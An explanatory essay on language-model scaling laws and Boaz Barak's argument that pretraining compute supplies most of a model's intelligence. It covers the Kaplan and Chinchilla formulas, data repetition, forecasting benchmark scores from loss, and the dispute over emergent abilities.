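# Scaling laws, training compute and where a language model's intelligence comes from

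## The claim and the argument behind it

A large language model is a program that predicts text. Given the beginning of a document, it assigns a probability to every possible next piece, and by picking one piece after another it can write an essay, answer an exam question or type commands into a computer. Developers train the model by adjusting the numbers in a network, over trillions of examples, until its predictions are good. Scaling laws are formulas, fitted to the results of many training runs, that relate the quality of the predictions to the size of the network and the amount of text and computation used to train it.

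According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), a survey of the evidence by more than 100 experts, AI systems improved over the past decade largely because developers ran larger training runs. A modern model is trained in several stages that use vastly different amounts of computation. In 2023 the computer scientist Boaz Barak argued that a model's intelligence comes almost entirely from the largest stage, in which it learns only to predict text, rather than from the later training that turns it into an assistant or an agent.

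### What training consists of

A model reads and writes text in tokens, which are short words or fragments of longer ones. Its parameters, or weights, are adjustable numbers that each set the strength of a connection in the network. At every position in the training text, the model gives each possible next token a probability. The loss at that position is −ln *p*, where *p* is the probability it gave the token that came next. The loss is 0.69 if *p* is one half and 4.6 if *p* is one in a hundred. Unless otherwise stated, a model's loss means the average over a large body of text, and lower is better. Training repeats an operation called the gradient step, which uses a batch of text to calculate which way each parameter should move to lower the loss, then moves all of them slightly.

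A FLOP, or floating-point operation, is a single piece of arithmetic, such as a multiplication. Training compute is the total number of FLOP used to train a model, unlike FLOP per second, which measures a chip's speed. *Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025) compared open models trained with anywhere from 10^18 to 10^25 FLOP.

Their own model, Olmo 3, is a good one to follow through the stages because they released the data and the intermediate versions. The developers, most of them at the Allen Institute for AI, first trained the larger version, which has 32 billion parameters, to predict the next token in 5.5 trillion tokens of web pages, academic papers and code. This stage, called pretraining, took about 9.5 days on 512 graphics processors (GPUs) and another 35 days on 1,024. It produces a base model. Given a school maths problem, a base model may answer it or may continue with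 a second problem, because worksheets list one problem after another.

Mid-training came next, with the same objective but different text. The developers did two parallel runs, each on 100 billion tokens richer in maths, code, instructions and worked reasoning, and then merged the results. A further 100 billion tokens, with many long documents, prepared the model for long inputs. *Midtraining Bridges Pretraining and Posttraining Distributions* (2025) notes that "mid-training" has no standard definition and uses it for any phase between pretraining and post-training, usually shorter than pretraining and longer than post-training.

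All later training is called post-training. In supervised fine-tuning, the model learns to imitate examples that pair a request with a good reply, after which it will answer the maths problem instead of extending the worksheet. Ettinger and colleagues followed this with preference tuning, on pairs of better and worse replies, and then with reinforcement learning (RL). In RL, the model's own attempts at the problem are scored, and training adjusts its parameters to make attempts like the high-scoring ones more likely. The method is called RL with verifiable rewards (RLVR) when the score comes from an automatic check, such as a known answer or a unit test for code, and RL from human feedback when it comes from people's preferences.

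Once trained, Olmo 3 Think writes out intermediate steps, called a chain of thought, before it answers. A longer chain of thought takes more computation each time somebody uses the model. This computation counts as inference compute rather than training compute, although training compute does include the computation used to generate attempts during RL.

Olmo 3 Think is a reasoner. To get an agent, a system that pursues a goal over many steps with tools such as a browser or a command line, developers add agentic training, in which the model acts, sees what happened and acts again. *Rufus-Air* (2026), an open recipe for post-training, has eight stages: supervised fine-tuning; RL on reasoning, on coding and on following instructions; three agent stages, for general tool use, coding and search; and RL from human feedback for qualities that no automatic check can score. Agentic data also appears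 before the agent stages. Records of general agents at work make up 39.6% of the examples in the recipe's supervised stage. *Priming Base Models for Agentic Post-Training* (2026) lists four recent coding models, among them GLM-5 and Composer 2, whose developers put hundreds of billions of tokens of agentic and other long material into mid-training, before post-training began.

### Barak's claim

Barak set out the idea in a short essay, *GPT as an "Intelligence Forklift"* (May 2023), which begins with physical strength. Olga Liashchuk can carry a 300-kilogram yoke for 24 metres in under 20 seconds. Barak cannot, but when he operates a forklift, he and the machine together are stronger than she is. If strength means what one can do with it, then it is a property of a system, and most of it can come from a part that has no aims.

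Barak proposed that a pretrained model is that kind of part. One can recast almost any problem with a digital question and a digital answer as continuing a sequence. For example, he imagined giving a future GPT a year's worth of physics papers and asking for the next one. So a very good predictor could be a very good problem-solver while only continuing sequences. The driver might be a person or another AI, which developers could make by fine-tuning or prompting the same model.

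Barak put the point more sharply in a comment under the essay, replying to readers who had raised an argument by the essayist Gwern that AI tools tend to turn into agents. He did not dispute that people can build agents or that agents are useful, but he claimed that it helps to separate intelligence from agency. Intelligence in AI, he wrote, is "a monotone function of the computational resources" used to build the model, including FLOP, data and model size. Monotone here means that adding resources never reduces intelligence. He argued that nobody can take 3.6 trillion gradient steps by letting a model act and wait for a reward, so if intelligence scales with compute, most of it must come from the next-token predictor. He reckoned that in a stock-trading agent built on GPT-4, the "forklift", GPT-4 itself, accounts for 99.9% of the computational resources.

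Daniel Kokotajlo, who forecasts AI progress, replied that much of this was familiar. He said the claim about the "bulk" was probably less interesting or less true than Barak thought, depending on what one wanted to conclude from it. Barak answered that the claim was either more interesting or more true than Kokotajlo realised.

*The (Local) Unit of Intelligence Is FLOPs* followed in June 2023 with a fuller statement of the claim. In it, Barak compares FLOP to money. Dollars measure wealth badly across countries and centuries, but within one place and time, the person with more dollars is roughly the wealthier one. He argues that FLOP measure intelligence in the same local way. He restricted the claim to transformers, the network design behind most current language models, and to developers who follow best practice in scaling up compute and data together, so it does not rank humans, elephants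 and GPT-4 on one scale. One reader objected that no amount of compute spent on a hash map, a simple look-up table, will produce intelligence. That is true, but it doesn't contradict the claim, which covers only transformers.

In the June post, Barak put pretraining at a trillion or more gradient steps and fine-tuning at fewer than a million, which gives pretraining more than 99.9% of the FLOP and perhaps as much as 99.9999%. The trillion only makes sense as a count of tokens. Olmo 3, for example, trained on 5.5 trillion tokens in batches of 8 million, which comes to about 690,000 gradient steps. Fine-tuning must then be counted in tokens too, but the conclusion still holds. A million fine-tuning examples of a thousand tokens each make a billion tokens, so a trillion tokens of pretraining would still be 99.9% of the total.

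More consequentially, the May comment gave 99.9% as a share of the computational resources, while the June post also applied it to intelligence. Barak wrote in the post that the pretrained model captures more than 99.9% of the intelligence and that fine-tuning is the cherry on the cake.

### The argument in steps

Written out, the reasoning looks like this.

1. Within one paradigm (one family of architectures, trained according to best practice), more training compute gives more intelligence.
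2. Nearly all training compute goes into pretraining.
3. A stage's share of the training compute is its share of the intelligence.

Conclusion: most of a model's intelligence comes from pretraining, and the product of pretraining is a predictor and not an agent.

Barak did not state premise 3 as a separate assumption, but the argument depends on it. Without it, we know that compute increases intelligence and where developers used the compute, but we can't infer what each stage contributed.

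Premise 1 risks being true by definition. Barak himself remarked that his claim might seem like a tautology, and he also phrased it in terms of "load-bearing gradient steps". If a step counts as load-bearing only when it makes the model more intelligent, or if best practice means whatever makes extra compute improve the model, then no evidence could count against the premise. It is a substantive claim only if we can identify best practice before we see the results.

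Premise 2 is an empirical claim about how developers use compute, and Barak explained why it held as of 2023. Pretraining can use any text from the internet, while fine-tuning needed data collected for the purpose and often labelled by hand. He also saw that this could change, since chess and Go programs generate their own training data by playing against themselves, which works because a game has a clear winner. He did not know what the general equivalent for language would be, though he suggested that a model might write scientific papers and referee them, and he thought the result could still be a forklift. Automatic checks in maths and programming have since provided a signal similar to winning a game. After the first release of Olmo 3, its developers continued their best RL run for 21 days on 224 GPUs, or about 4,700 GPU-days, compared with roughly 41,000 for pretraining. GPU-days are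 only a rough guide to FLOP, but this ratio is far higher than one part in a thousand.

Whether premise 3 is true depends largely on what "intelligence" means. Barak granted that fine-tuning can make a huge difference to how useful a model is. On Chatbot Arena, a site that ranks chatbots, he saw small, well-tuned models compete decently with models that had ten times the parameters, and so roughly a hundred times the training compute. He argued that usefulness and intelligence are different things. They may be, but if we count everything that fine-tuning adds as usefulness, the premise is true by definition and no experiment can test it. It is also true by definition if we measure intelligence in FLOP. Barak doubted that IQ exams designed for humans would be a better measure, and he offered no other, so the practical substitute is capability, meaning what a model can do on tasks, as measured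 by tests. If intelligence means capability, premise 3 could turn out to be false.

Mid-training is a weak point in the conclusion. It has the same objective as pretraining, since the model is still predicting the next token, but its purpose is closer to that of the training that follows. When the text consists of agents using tools, the model gets a lot of practice at continuing an agent's work. Anyone dividing the credit between "the predictor" and "the agent" first has to decide which of them should get credit for the hundreds of billions of tokens used in mid-training.

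### Order, prediction and credit

The claim that intelligence comes from compute can mean three things. The first is that compute *orders* capability, so of two models in the same family, the one with more training compute does at least as well. The second is that compute *predicts* capability, so one can calculate a model's score before training it. The third is that one can *credit* capability to a stage of training and say how much of the final score pretraining produced. Barak's "monotone function" implies only the first.

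Ordering does not give prediction. Suppose that models trained with 10^22, 10^23 and 10^24 FLOP score 20, 21 and 22 on some test. A model trained with 10^25 might score 23, or it might score 80. Both fit a monotone function, which excludes only a fall below 22. To predict the score we need to know the shape of the curve, and also that the shape will hold beyond the last point. Practitioners run into a related difficulty with loss. For *Priming Base Models for Agentic Post-Training*, the researchers compared versions of a base model by giving each one an identical round of fine-tuning, because bits-per-byte, a form of loss, did not reliably predict how the versions would perform afterwards. (That was a comparison between training choices and not between amounts of compute, so it does not count against the ordering.)

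Ranking models by training compute also doesn't show how much each part of training contributed. The proportional rule in premise 3 can fail even within a single stage. Suppose a run gains five points each time its accumulated compute grows tenfold. The stretch from 10^22 to 10^23 FLOP uses 9% of a total of 10^24, and the stretch from 10^23 to 10^24 uses 90%, yet each adds the same five points. Across stages, the gains could be divided in almost any proportion. On MATH, a set of competition problems, Ettinger and colleagues report 43.8 for the 32-billion-parameter base model and 96.2 for Olmo 3.1 Think, the version with the extended RL run. The model with more training compute did better, as the ordering requires, and more than half of the final score appeared after the base model was complete. But I would not read that gap as the contribution of post-training, because the two scores come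 from different test suites and the finished model also uses far more inference compute on its chains of thought.

The stages also depend on one another. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) describes an experiment, OctoThinker, in which the same RL recipe greatly improved reasoning in a Qwen model but failed entirely on a Llama model. The guide attributes the difference to mid-training. Qwen's had included a lot of reasoning, and the base model already showed some self-correction, which RL could then reinforce. Suppose a base model scores 10, mid-training raises its score to 15, and adding RL raises it to 40, but RL without mid-training leaves it at 10. RL then adds 25 points with mid-training and none without it, while mid-training adds 30 points if RL follows and 5 if it doesn't. More compute never lowers the score in these cases, so the ordering holds, but it doesn't determine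 which figure is the right one for each stage.

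## How loss depends on training compute

The strongest evidence for Barak's first premise, that more training compute gives more intelligence, comes from measurements of loss during pretraining. Researchers can measure loss precisely and can often forecast it before a run begins, though loss is not the same as capability.

To make a scaling law, researchers pick several small compute budgets and train models of different sizes at each one. Smaller models get more text, so that every run at a given budget uses the same amount of compute. They then fit a curve through the best loss at each budget, extend it to a much larger budget and, if they have enough compute, train a model there to check the forecast. The Marin team did this with an open family of models called Delphi. The team reports, on the model card for *delphi 3e20 6.7Bparams 7Btokens*, one of the smaller Delphi models, that it registered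 a forecast in advance for a run of 10^23 FLOP, with 25 billion parameters and 600 billion tokens. The forecast took 300 times less compute than the run and came within 0.2% of the final loss.

### Two formulas

Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues (2020), in *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models*, trained models with between 768 and 1.5 billion parameters on up to 23 billion tokens of web text. As long as each model had a suitable size and enough data, the loss followed a power law in compute:

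L(C) = (C₀ / C)^0.050

Here C is training compute and C₀ is a fitted constant. In a power law, multiplying the input by a given factor always multiplies the output by a fixed factor, regardless of the starting value. Ten times the compute multiplies the loss by 10^−0.05, or about 0.89, whether the budget grows from 10^18 to 10^19 FLOP or from 10^20 to 10^21. The relation is a straight line on a chart with logarithmic axes, and it held across eight orders of magnitude of compute. With the number of parameters fixed, large changes in the network's width and depth changed the loss by only a few percent.

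According to this formula, enough compute would bring the loss to zero. Kaplan and colleagues knew that the curve had to flatten before then, because nobody can predict text perfectly. A sentence that begins "My sister's name is" could continue in thousands of ways. Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022), in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, gave this unpredictability its own term. Researchers call their formula the Chinchilla law, after the model they trained to test it:

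L(N, D) = E + A/N^α + B/D^β

N is the number of parameters and D the number of training tokens. E is the loss of a perfect predictor, which depends only on the text. A/N^α is the extra loss from the network's limited size, and B/D^β is the extra loss from the limited amount of training text. The other letters are constants, which Hoffmann and colleagues fitted to more than 400 training runs.

Training compute C is approximately 6ND. The model performs about one multiplication and one addition per parameter to predict each token, and calculating the gradient takes about twice as many operations, for a total of six per parameter per token. With a fixed compute budget, a larger model must therefore be trained on less text. Raising N by 1% means lowering D by about 1%, which cuts the parameter term by about α percent and raises the data term by about β percent. Loss is lowest when these changes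 cancel, which happens when αA/N^α = βB/D^β. If α and β are about equal, the best N and the best D both grow roughly as the square root of compute.

### A worked example

*Chinchilla Scaling* (Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues, 2024) refitted the formula to data from the original runs and obtained E = 1.8172, A = 482.01, α = 0.3478, B = 2085.43 and β = 0.3658. With these constants, the formula gives the following losses.

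| Run | Compute (FLOP) | Parameters | Tokens | Parameter term | Data term | Predicted loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chinchilla | 5.88 × 10^23 | 70 billion | 1.4 trillion | 0.0815 | 0.0752 | 1.9739 |
| Ten times the compute, good split | 5.88 × 10^24 | 221 billion | 4.43 trillion | 0.0546 | 0.0493 | 1.9211 |
| Ten times the compute, bad split | 5.88 × 10^24 | 10 billion | 98 trillion | 0.1603 | 0.0159 | 1.9934 |
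| Megatron-Turing NLG | 8.59 × 10^23 | 530 billion | 270 billion | 0.0403 | 0.1373 | 1.9948 |

Using ten times Chinchilla's compute well lowers the loss by 0.053. Another tenfold increase would lower it by only 0.035, because each one removes about a third of the remaining loss above the floor. The first increase raises the model's average (geometric mean) probability for the correct token from 13.9% to 14.6%, and even a perfect predictor would reach only 16.2%. These changes are small, but their effect on what a model can do may or may not be.

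The bad split gives the same tenfold budget to a model with only 10 billion parameters, and its predicted loss is higher than Chinchilla's. Megatron-Turing NLG, a real model from before Chinchilla, had the opposite problem of too little text for its size. It used about 46% more compute than Chinchilla but only 270 billion tokens of text, so its data term alone is 0.137. With that little text, no number of parameters could have brought its predicted loss below 1.954. The two models' real losses aren't directly comparable because their developers used different data, but Chinchilla did better on three of the four common-sense benchmarks for which Hoffmann and colleagues give scores for both.

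Smaller errors in the split between parameters and tokens raise the loss much less. Chinchilla was trained on 20 tokens per parameter. With 70 at the same compute budget, its predicted loss would have been only 0.004 higher. The formula can therefore give nearly the right loss even when its estimate of the best split is imprecise, and researchers disagreed about the best split for years.

### Why the early estimates disagreed

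Kaplan and colleagues concluded that developers with ten times the compute should make the model 5.5 times larger and use only 1.8 times as much text. Hoffmann and colleagues recommended making both about 3.2 times larger. Most developers had followed a version of Kaplan's advice. GPT-3, with 175 billion parameters, and DeepMind's Gopher, with 280 billion, each trained on about 300 billion tokens.

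To test their advice, Hoffmann and colleagues trained Chinchilla with about the same compute as Gopher but made it a quarter of the size and used more than four times as much text. Chinchilla predicted text better than Gopher on every subset of the Pile, a standard collection of documents. But they warned that a model trained on four times as much text is more likely to have seen the test passages, so they put more weight on exam-style tests. Chinchilla also did better on most of those.

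Hoffmann and colleagues suspected that Kaplan and colleagues had gone wrong with the learning rate, which sets how far each gradient step moves the parameters. Developers usually lower it gradually during a run, and Kaplan and colleagues had used one schedule for runs of every length. Porian, Wortsman and colleagues (2024) tested this explanation with more than 900 training runs in *Resolving Discrepancies in Compute-Optimal Scaling of Language Models*. They reproduced the older result, then removed the differences between the two methods one at a time and measured how each change affected the exponent *a* in the rule that the best model size grows with training compute C as C^*a*. An exponent of 0.5 would match Hoffmann and colleagues' result.

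The older method gave an *a* of 0.84 on a collection of web text. Kaplan and colleagues had left out the compute used by the network's last layer, which scores each possible next token. This understated compute by about 10% for larger models and about 90% for the smallest, and correcting it lowered *a* to 0.71. They had also begun every run with a long warmup, during which the learning rate climbs from near zero. For small models, the warmup could last longer than an entire efficient run. Shortening the warmup lowered *a* further, to 0.60.

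Hoffmann and colleagues had suggested matching the decay of the learning rate to the length of each run, but this brought *a* only to 0.57. Tuning the learning rate, the batch size and one other optimiser setting separately for each model size closed the gap, giving 0.50 even with no decay. The faults in the older method distorted the smallest runs most, which tilted the fitted line, and extrapolating from that line led to bad advice about very large models.

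Hoffmann and colleagues had made a mistake too. They estimated the best split by three methods. Two gave about 20 tokens per parameter, but the constants they published for the formula implied about 70. Besiroglu and colleagues reconstructed 240 of the original runs from the positions and colours of points on a published chart. They found that the fitting program had stopped too early because it averaged the errors over the runs instead of adding them up, and one of the original paper's lead authors confirmed this. Rounding the exponent β from 0.2849 to 0.28 made the published formula fit even worse. The reported confidence intervals were so narrow that they would have required about 600,000 runs. The refitted constants imply about 20 tokens per parameter, so the original practical advice still holds.

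Researchers now use both laws mainly as starting points. *Deriving Scaling Laws for OpenEuroLLM Models* (2026) fits the Chinchilla formula and checks it on a 1.7-billion-parameter model kept out of the fit. The fit improved when the formula let model size and data interact, instead of giving each its own separate term. *Skaling* (2026) joins the two differently, with an extra exponent that equals 1 in the Chinchilla law. At the largest budgets, its best ratio of tokens to parameters differs from Chinchilla's by a factor of up to 100. With the constants used above and Chinchilla's budget, a hundredfold error in the ratio would raise the loss by 0.057, slightly more than the reduction from a tenfold increase in compute.

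Developers also have good reasons to depart from the best split. As *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) points out, 20 tokens per parameter is optimal only for minimising training loss at a fixed training budget. A smaller model takes less compute each time it is used, so it can be worth training one for longer than the formula recommends. Olmo 3 had about 170 tokens per parameter. According to the formula, a run with the best split could have reached the same loss with about two-thirds of the compute, but the model would have been more than twice as large. Trinity Large, described in the *Arcee Trinity Large Technical Report* (2026), trained on 17 trillion tokens. It has 400 billion parameters but uses only 13 billion for any one token, which makes about 1,300 tokens per active parameter.

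### When the text runs out

The Chinchilla law assumes that every training token is new. Hoffmann and colleagues projected that the best split of compute between parameters and tokens would require 21 trillion tokens for a model with one trillion parameters and 216 trillion for a model with ten trillion. Public text written by people is growing more slowly than compute. Some of the 17 trillion tokens used to train Trinity Large were synthetic, and many developers train on the same text for more than one epoch, or full pass.

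Repeating training text a few times does little harm. In *What Is a Repeated Token Worth?*, Chai and Xiong (2026) trained models with 23 million to 361 million parameters for up to 16 epochs and compared them with models trained only on fresh text. A token in the second epoch was worth between 0.87 and 1.02 of a fresh one. The value then declined, and repeated tokens were worth on average half as much as fresh ones after four or five epochs at ordinary training lengths, or after about ten epochs at 300 tokens per parameter. *Larger Datasets Can Be Repeated More* (2025) gives evidence, from a mathematical analysis of a simpler learning problem and from language-model experiments, that larger datasets can be repeated more times before repetition stops helping.

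Beyond that point, more training can do damage. In about a quarter of the cases where Chai and Xiong could make the comparison, a model that had repeated its text ended with a higher loss than one that had read the same text once. Older formulas could not represent this. Muennighoff and colleagues had proposed in 2023 that repeated tokens count as a shrinking amount of fresh data, which allows the benefit to fall to nothing but never below. Lovelace, Belardi and colleagues (2026), in *Prescriptive Scaling Laws for Data Constrained Training*, added a penalty for overfitting, which is the tendency of a model to learn the peculiarities of its training text at the expense of patterns that hold elsewhere. In its simplest form, their formula is

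L = E + A/N^α + B/D^β + P · R · N/U

where U is the number of distinct tokens, R the number of epochs after the first, D the total including repeats, and P a fitted constant. The penalty grows with each repeat, and it grows faster for a large model on a small dataset.

The researchers tested each formula by training models with the size and number of epochs it predicted to be best. For 500 million distinct tokens and 10^19 FLOP, the Chinchilla law's optimum was 390 million parameters and 8 epochs, which gave a loss of 2.94. With twice the compute, its optimum was 700 million parameters and 10 epochs, and the loss rose to 3.02. A fuller version of the researchers' own formula had an optimum of 2.2 billion parameters and 3 epochs at the larger budget, which gave a loss of 2.88. These losses are the natural logarithms of the perplexities they reported. Doubling the compute therefore raised or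 lowered the loss depending on how they divided it between model size and epochs.

Chai and Xiong's fit also implies that extra compute eventually stops lowering the loss. With half a billion distinct tokens, it predicts the lowest loss at 164 million parameters and 5.3 epochs. Within the tested range, using more compute than that raises the predicted loss, however it is divided between parameters and epochs. The best achievable loss still never rises with compute, because a developer can leave the extra compute unused.

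The ceiling depends on the training method. Lovelace and colleagues found that strong weight decay, which continually pulls the parameters towards zero during training, reduced the overfitting penalty by about 70%. *Pre-training under infinite compute* (2025) combined such measures with ensembling, which pools the predictions of several separately trained models. It estimated that at 200 million tokens, with unlimited compute, this combination would match the baseline method using about a fifth of the data. All of these experiments used small models and datasets, so they show how a shortage of text changes the curve, but not the compute budget at which the largest developers will run short of text.

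### How far the law holds

Scaling studies show that, over the range tested, the lowest loss a given amount of compute can reach falls smoothly as compute grows, if the training recipe is fixed and there is enough fresh text. We can therefore use compute to predict the size of a difference in loss as well as its direction. A prediction error of 0.2%, such as Marin's, would be about 0.004 on a loss near 2, while a tenfold increase in compute lowers the loss by about 0.05.

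The law does not describe every run, as Megatron-Turing NLG and the repeated-data experiments show, and its constants do not carry over from one setting to another. Kaplan and colleagues noted that some of their constants depend on how text is divided into tokens, and Porian and colleagues substantially changed the best split of compute between model size and data just by tuning the optimiser. When Hoffmann and colleagues repeated their analysis on computer code, they found that model size should grow slightly faster with compute than on web text, with an exponent of 0.53 instead of 0.50. For this reason, *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a textbook on deep learning theory, presents a scaling law as a local empirical model and not a universal theorem.

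Extrapolating a scaling law is riskier than a good fit suggests. Hoffmann and colleagues fitted separate lines to the smallest, middle and largest thirds of their best runs and got different projections from each. Some curvature is expected, because the total loss curves on logarithmic axes even when the part above the floor follows a power law exactly. *On the origin of neural scaling laws* (2026) reports that leaving out the floor badly underestimates the exponents. Kaplan and colleagues' exponent of 0.050 describes the whole loss, while the refitted Chinchilla constants give an exponent of about 0.18 for the part above the floor. In *Conformalized Scaling Laws*, Bukkapatnam and Karuturi show in simulations that the standard confidence intervals contain the true loss less often than they should when the budget lies beyond the fitted data. None of these studies gives reason to think that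 the trend continues indefinitely.

### Why the curve might be a power law

Researchers haven't agreed on why loss follows a power law, though a theory would help settle how far one can extend the power law. In one leading explanation, predicting text well requires a huge number of separate pieces of knowledge, from common grammar to obscure facts, and a model learns the most frequently needed ones first. The frequency with which the *k*-th most common piece is needed is assumed to be proportional to 1/k^(1+a). A model that has learned the first *n* pieces still makes errors on the rest, whose frequencies add up to an amount roughly proportional to 1/n^a. If *n* grows in proportion to the number of parameters, the loss above the floor is a power law in parameters with exponent *a*. With *a* = 0.35, close to the refitted α, learning ten times as many pieces reduces that excess loss to 45%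 of its previous value.

*Emergent One-Third Scaling Law as Attention Tries to Concentrate* (2026) offers a rival explanation that doesn't assume a power law in the data. Transformers use a function called softmax to turn scores into probabilities. As training pushes some of these probabilities close to 1, the gradients shrink and learning slows. The paper predicts that the loss will then fall as a power law in the amount of data, with an exponent of one third. The refitted Chinchilla exponents are fairly close to that, at 0.35 for parameters and 0.37 for data, each with a standard error of 0.02. If both were exactly one third, the loss above the floor would fall as C^(−1/6). In *Neural Scaling Universality* (2026), a curve with that exponent fits the best Chinchilla runs almost perfectly, though there are only seven of them.

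If the exponent comes from the frequencies of patterns in text, developers could make the loss fall faster as compute grows by choosing different text. If it comes from softmax, better text might lower the whole curve, but ten times the compute would still remove only about a third of the loss above the floor.

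## From lower loss to better performance on tasks

We can know a model's loss to within 0.2% and still not know whether it can add two four-digit numbers, because loss is an average over many tokens and very few of them depend on arithmetic. Scaling laws for loss support Barak's first premise only to the extent that lower loss brings higher test scores. They can be used to forecast capability only if the relation between loss and test scores is regular enough to extend to larger models.

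### Two ways to forecast a score

One method goes through the loss. A developer fits a scaling law that converts compute into loss, then fits a second curve that converts loss into accuracy on a particular test. The second curve is usually S-shaped, because a model that knows nothing still scores at chance on a multiple-choice test and no model can score above 100%. Hu, Pan and colleagues (2026), in *Neural Neural Scaling Laws*, give the usual logistic form, which one can write as

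accuracy = b + a / (1 + e^(k(L − L₀)))

L is the loss, b is the score from guessing, a is the difference between b and the maximum score, L₀ is the loss at which a model scores halfway between the two, and k is how steeply the score rises as the loss falls.

Suppose that b is 0.25, a is 0.70, L₀ is 1.95 and k is 30 for a four-choice test. I made up these constants, but I take the losses from the refitted Chinchilla law. With a good split between parameters and tokens, a model trained with a tenth of Chinchilla's compute would score 28%. Chinchilla itself would score 48%, a model with ten times its compute 74%, and one with a hundred times 86%. Each tenfold increase in compute lowers the loss by less than the one before, but the second raises accuracy the most because the S-curve is steepest there.

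Errors in the forecast loss also matter more on the steep part of the curve, where an error of 0.004 near the midpoint moves the forecast score by about two points. Having no models on the steep part is a much bigger problem. If a team's largest model scores 28%, all its data come from the flat bottom of the curve, and many combinations of k and L₀ would fit them about equally well.

Developers can make the first step more relevant by forecasting the loss on the test's correct answers instead of on general text. *Revisiting the Scaling Properties of Downstream Metrics in Large Language Model Training* (Krajewski, Shidani and colleagues, 2025) reports that the developers of Llama 3 did this for multiple-choice tests, then used an S-curve to predict accuracy from that loss.

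The other method skips the loss and fits accuracy directly to training compute. Krajewski and colleagues propose

−ln Q = A / C^α

where C is compute, A and α are constants for the test, and Q is accuracy, rescaled on multiple-choice tests so that guessing scores zero. This is another power law, so each tenfold increase in compute multiplies −ln Q by the same factor. If that factor is one half, a model at 1% goes to 10%, then 32%, 56% and 75% with successive tenfold increases. So this formula also gives an S-shape. OpenAI used a direct forecast for GPT-4, extrapolating the average logarithm of its pass rate on HumanEval, a set of programming problems, from models trained with as little as a thousandth of the compute.

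### A smooth gain that looks sudden

Copying out a ten-digit number takes ten correct steps in a row, and one mistake makes the whole answer wrong. If a model gets each step right with probability *p*, and mistakes at different steps are independent, it completes the task with probability *p*^10. If *p* rises smoothly from 50% to 95% as developers train larger models, the probability of completing the task rises from about 0.1% to about 60%.

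| Accuracy per step | Loss per step | Average correct steps out of ten | All ten correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.693 | 5.0 | 0.1% |
| 60% | 0.511 | 6.0 | 0.6% |
| 70% | 0.357 | 7.0 | 2.8% |
| 80% | 0.223 | 8.0 | 10.7% |
| 90% | 0.105 | 9.0 | 34.9% |
| 95% | 0.051 | 9.5 | 59.9% |

Raising accuracy per step from 50% to 70% adds less than three percentage points to the success rate on the whole task, while raising it from 90% to 95% adds 25. On a chart with an ordinary axis, the success rate therefore stays near zero and then rises sharply, even though the model improves gradually. On a logarithmic axis, the curve is steepest at the start, because the success rate multiplies by six as accuracy per step rises from 50% to 60%.

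A small test makes the jump look even sharper. On 100 problems, models with 50% and 60% accuracy per step would each score zero more often than not. If both scored zero, an experimenter would see no progress from one to the other. Counting correct steps would reveal the improvement, and the experimenter could use it to forecast the later rise in the success rate. So researchers can predict a sudden rise in a score if they measure the right thing beforehand, such as accuracy per step.

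The example also suggests why the direct formula might work. The negative logarithm of *p*^10 is ten times the loss per step. If the loss per step falls as a power law in compute, then −ln Q falls as a power law with the same exponent. A longer task has a larger A, so it needs more compute to reach a given success rate. (Krajewski and colleagues chose their formula because it fitted, and say that they don't yet have an explanation for it. This is one possible explanation, at least for tasks made of many similar steps.)

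### The dispute over emergent abilities

*Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (Wei, Tay and colleagues, 2022) calls an ability emergent if smaller models lack it and larger models have it, so nobody could have predicted it by extrapolating the smaller models' scores. On an arithmetic test from BIG-Bench, a collection of over 200 benchmarks, GPT-3 models scored close to zero over several orders of magnitude of training compute, then their scores jumped at about 2 × 10^22 FLOP. The scores of Google's LaMDA models jumped similarly at about 10^23 FLOP. On MMLU, a multiple-choice exam in 57 subjects, models trained with about 10^22 FLOP or less did no better than guessing, while those trained with 3 to 5 × 10^23 FLOP did much better.

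Their most instructive case is Word in Context, a test of whether a word has the same meaning in two sentences. Given one worked example, GPT-3 did no better than chance, even at its largest size. Its developers suspected the architecture or the training objective, and proposed training a different kind of model. But Google's PaLM, with a broadly similar design and about eight times GPT-3's compute, scored above chance. Both GPT-3's flat curve and its developers' explanation for it would have led to the wrong prediction that more scale wouldn't help.

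Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo (2023) replied in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* by generalizing the calculation in the ten-step example to any number of steps. They argued that most of the jumps came from researchers' choice of measure. Exact match gives no credit for an answer with one wrong digit, so it turns a smooth gain per token into a sharp bend. Scoring a multiple-choice answer as right or wrong can do the same, since a model gets no credit for raising its probability of the right option from 5% to 40% if it still gives 45% to a wrong one.

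To test this, the researchers had the GPT-3 family multiply two-digit numbers and add four-digit numbers. Under exact match, performance on longer answers showed the familiar jump. When they scored the same outputs by how many tokens were wrong, performance improved smoothly with model size. With more test problems, they found that even the smallest models were above chance under exact match. More than 92% of the emergent abilities that others had claimed on BIG-Bench appeared under either exact match or right-or-wrong multiple choice, even though BIG-Bench often scores a task in several ways. For LaMDA, where the researchers had suitable data, the jumps on multiple-choice tasks disappeared under the Brier score, which measures the squared distance between a model's probabilities and the correct answer.

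Schaeffer and colleagues acknowledge that the independence assumption is false, which limits where their argument applies. If a model either knows the method for a problem or does not, its mistakes are correlated, and in the extreme case it completes all ten steps as often as it completes one. The success rate would then equal *p*, without the bend that independent mistakes produce. For arithmetic, at least, accuracy fell with the length of the answer approximately as it would if mistakes were independent.

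Wei and colleagues had anticipated much of this. On six BIG-Bench tasks, they had found that the loss on the correct answers improved even among small models that scored near chance. But they thought the choice of measure did not fully explain the jumps, because it did not explain why the quality of intermediate steps rose above random or predict the scale at which a score would start to rise sharply. So the two papers disagree less about the data than the word "mirage" suggests. They differ over whether there is always a measure that improves smoothly when a score jumps, and whether researchers can find that measure before the jump happens.

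Smooth measures do not always remove the jump. In *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective*, Du, Zeng and colleagues (2024) tested models throughout pretraining on MMLU and C-Eval, a similar exam in Chinese. They plotted accuracy, the probability of the correct choice and the Brier score against pretraining loss. All three stayed roughly flat until the loss fell below a threshold, and then improved. The LaMDA result concerned different tasks, so the two findings are compatible. Loss on general text can therefore fall for a long time without visible improvement on a particular exam, even when the scoring gives partial credit.

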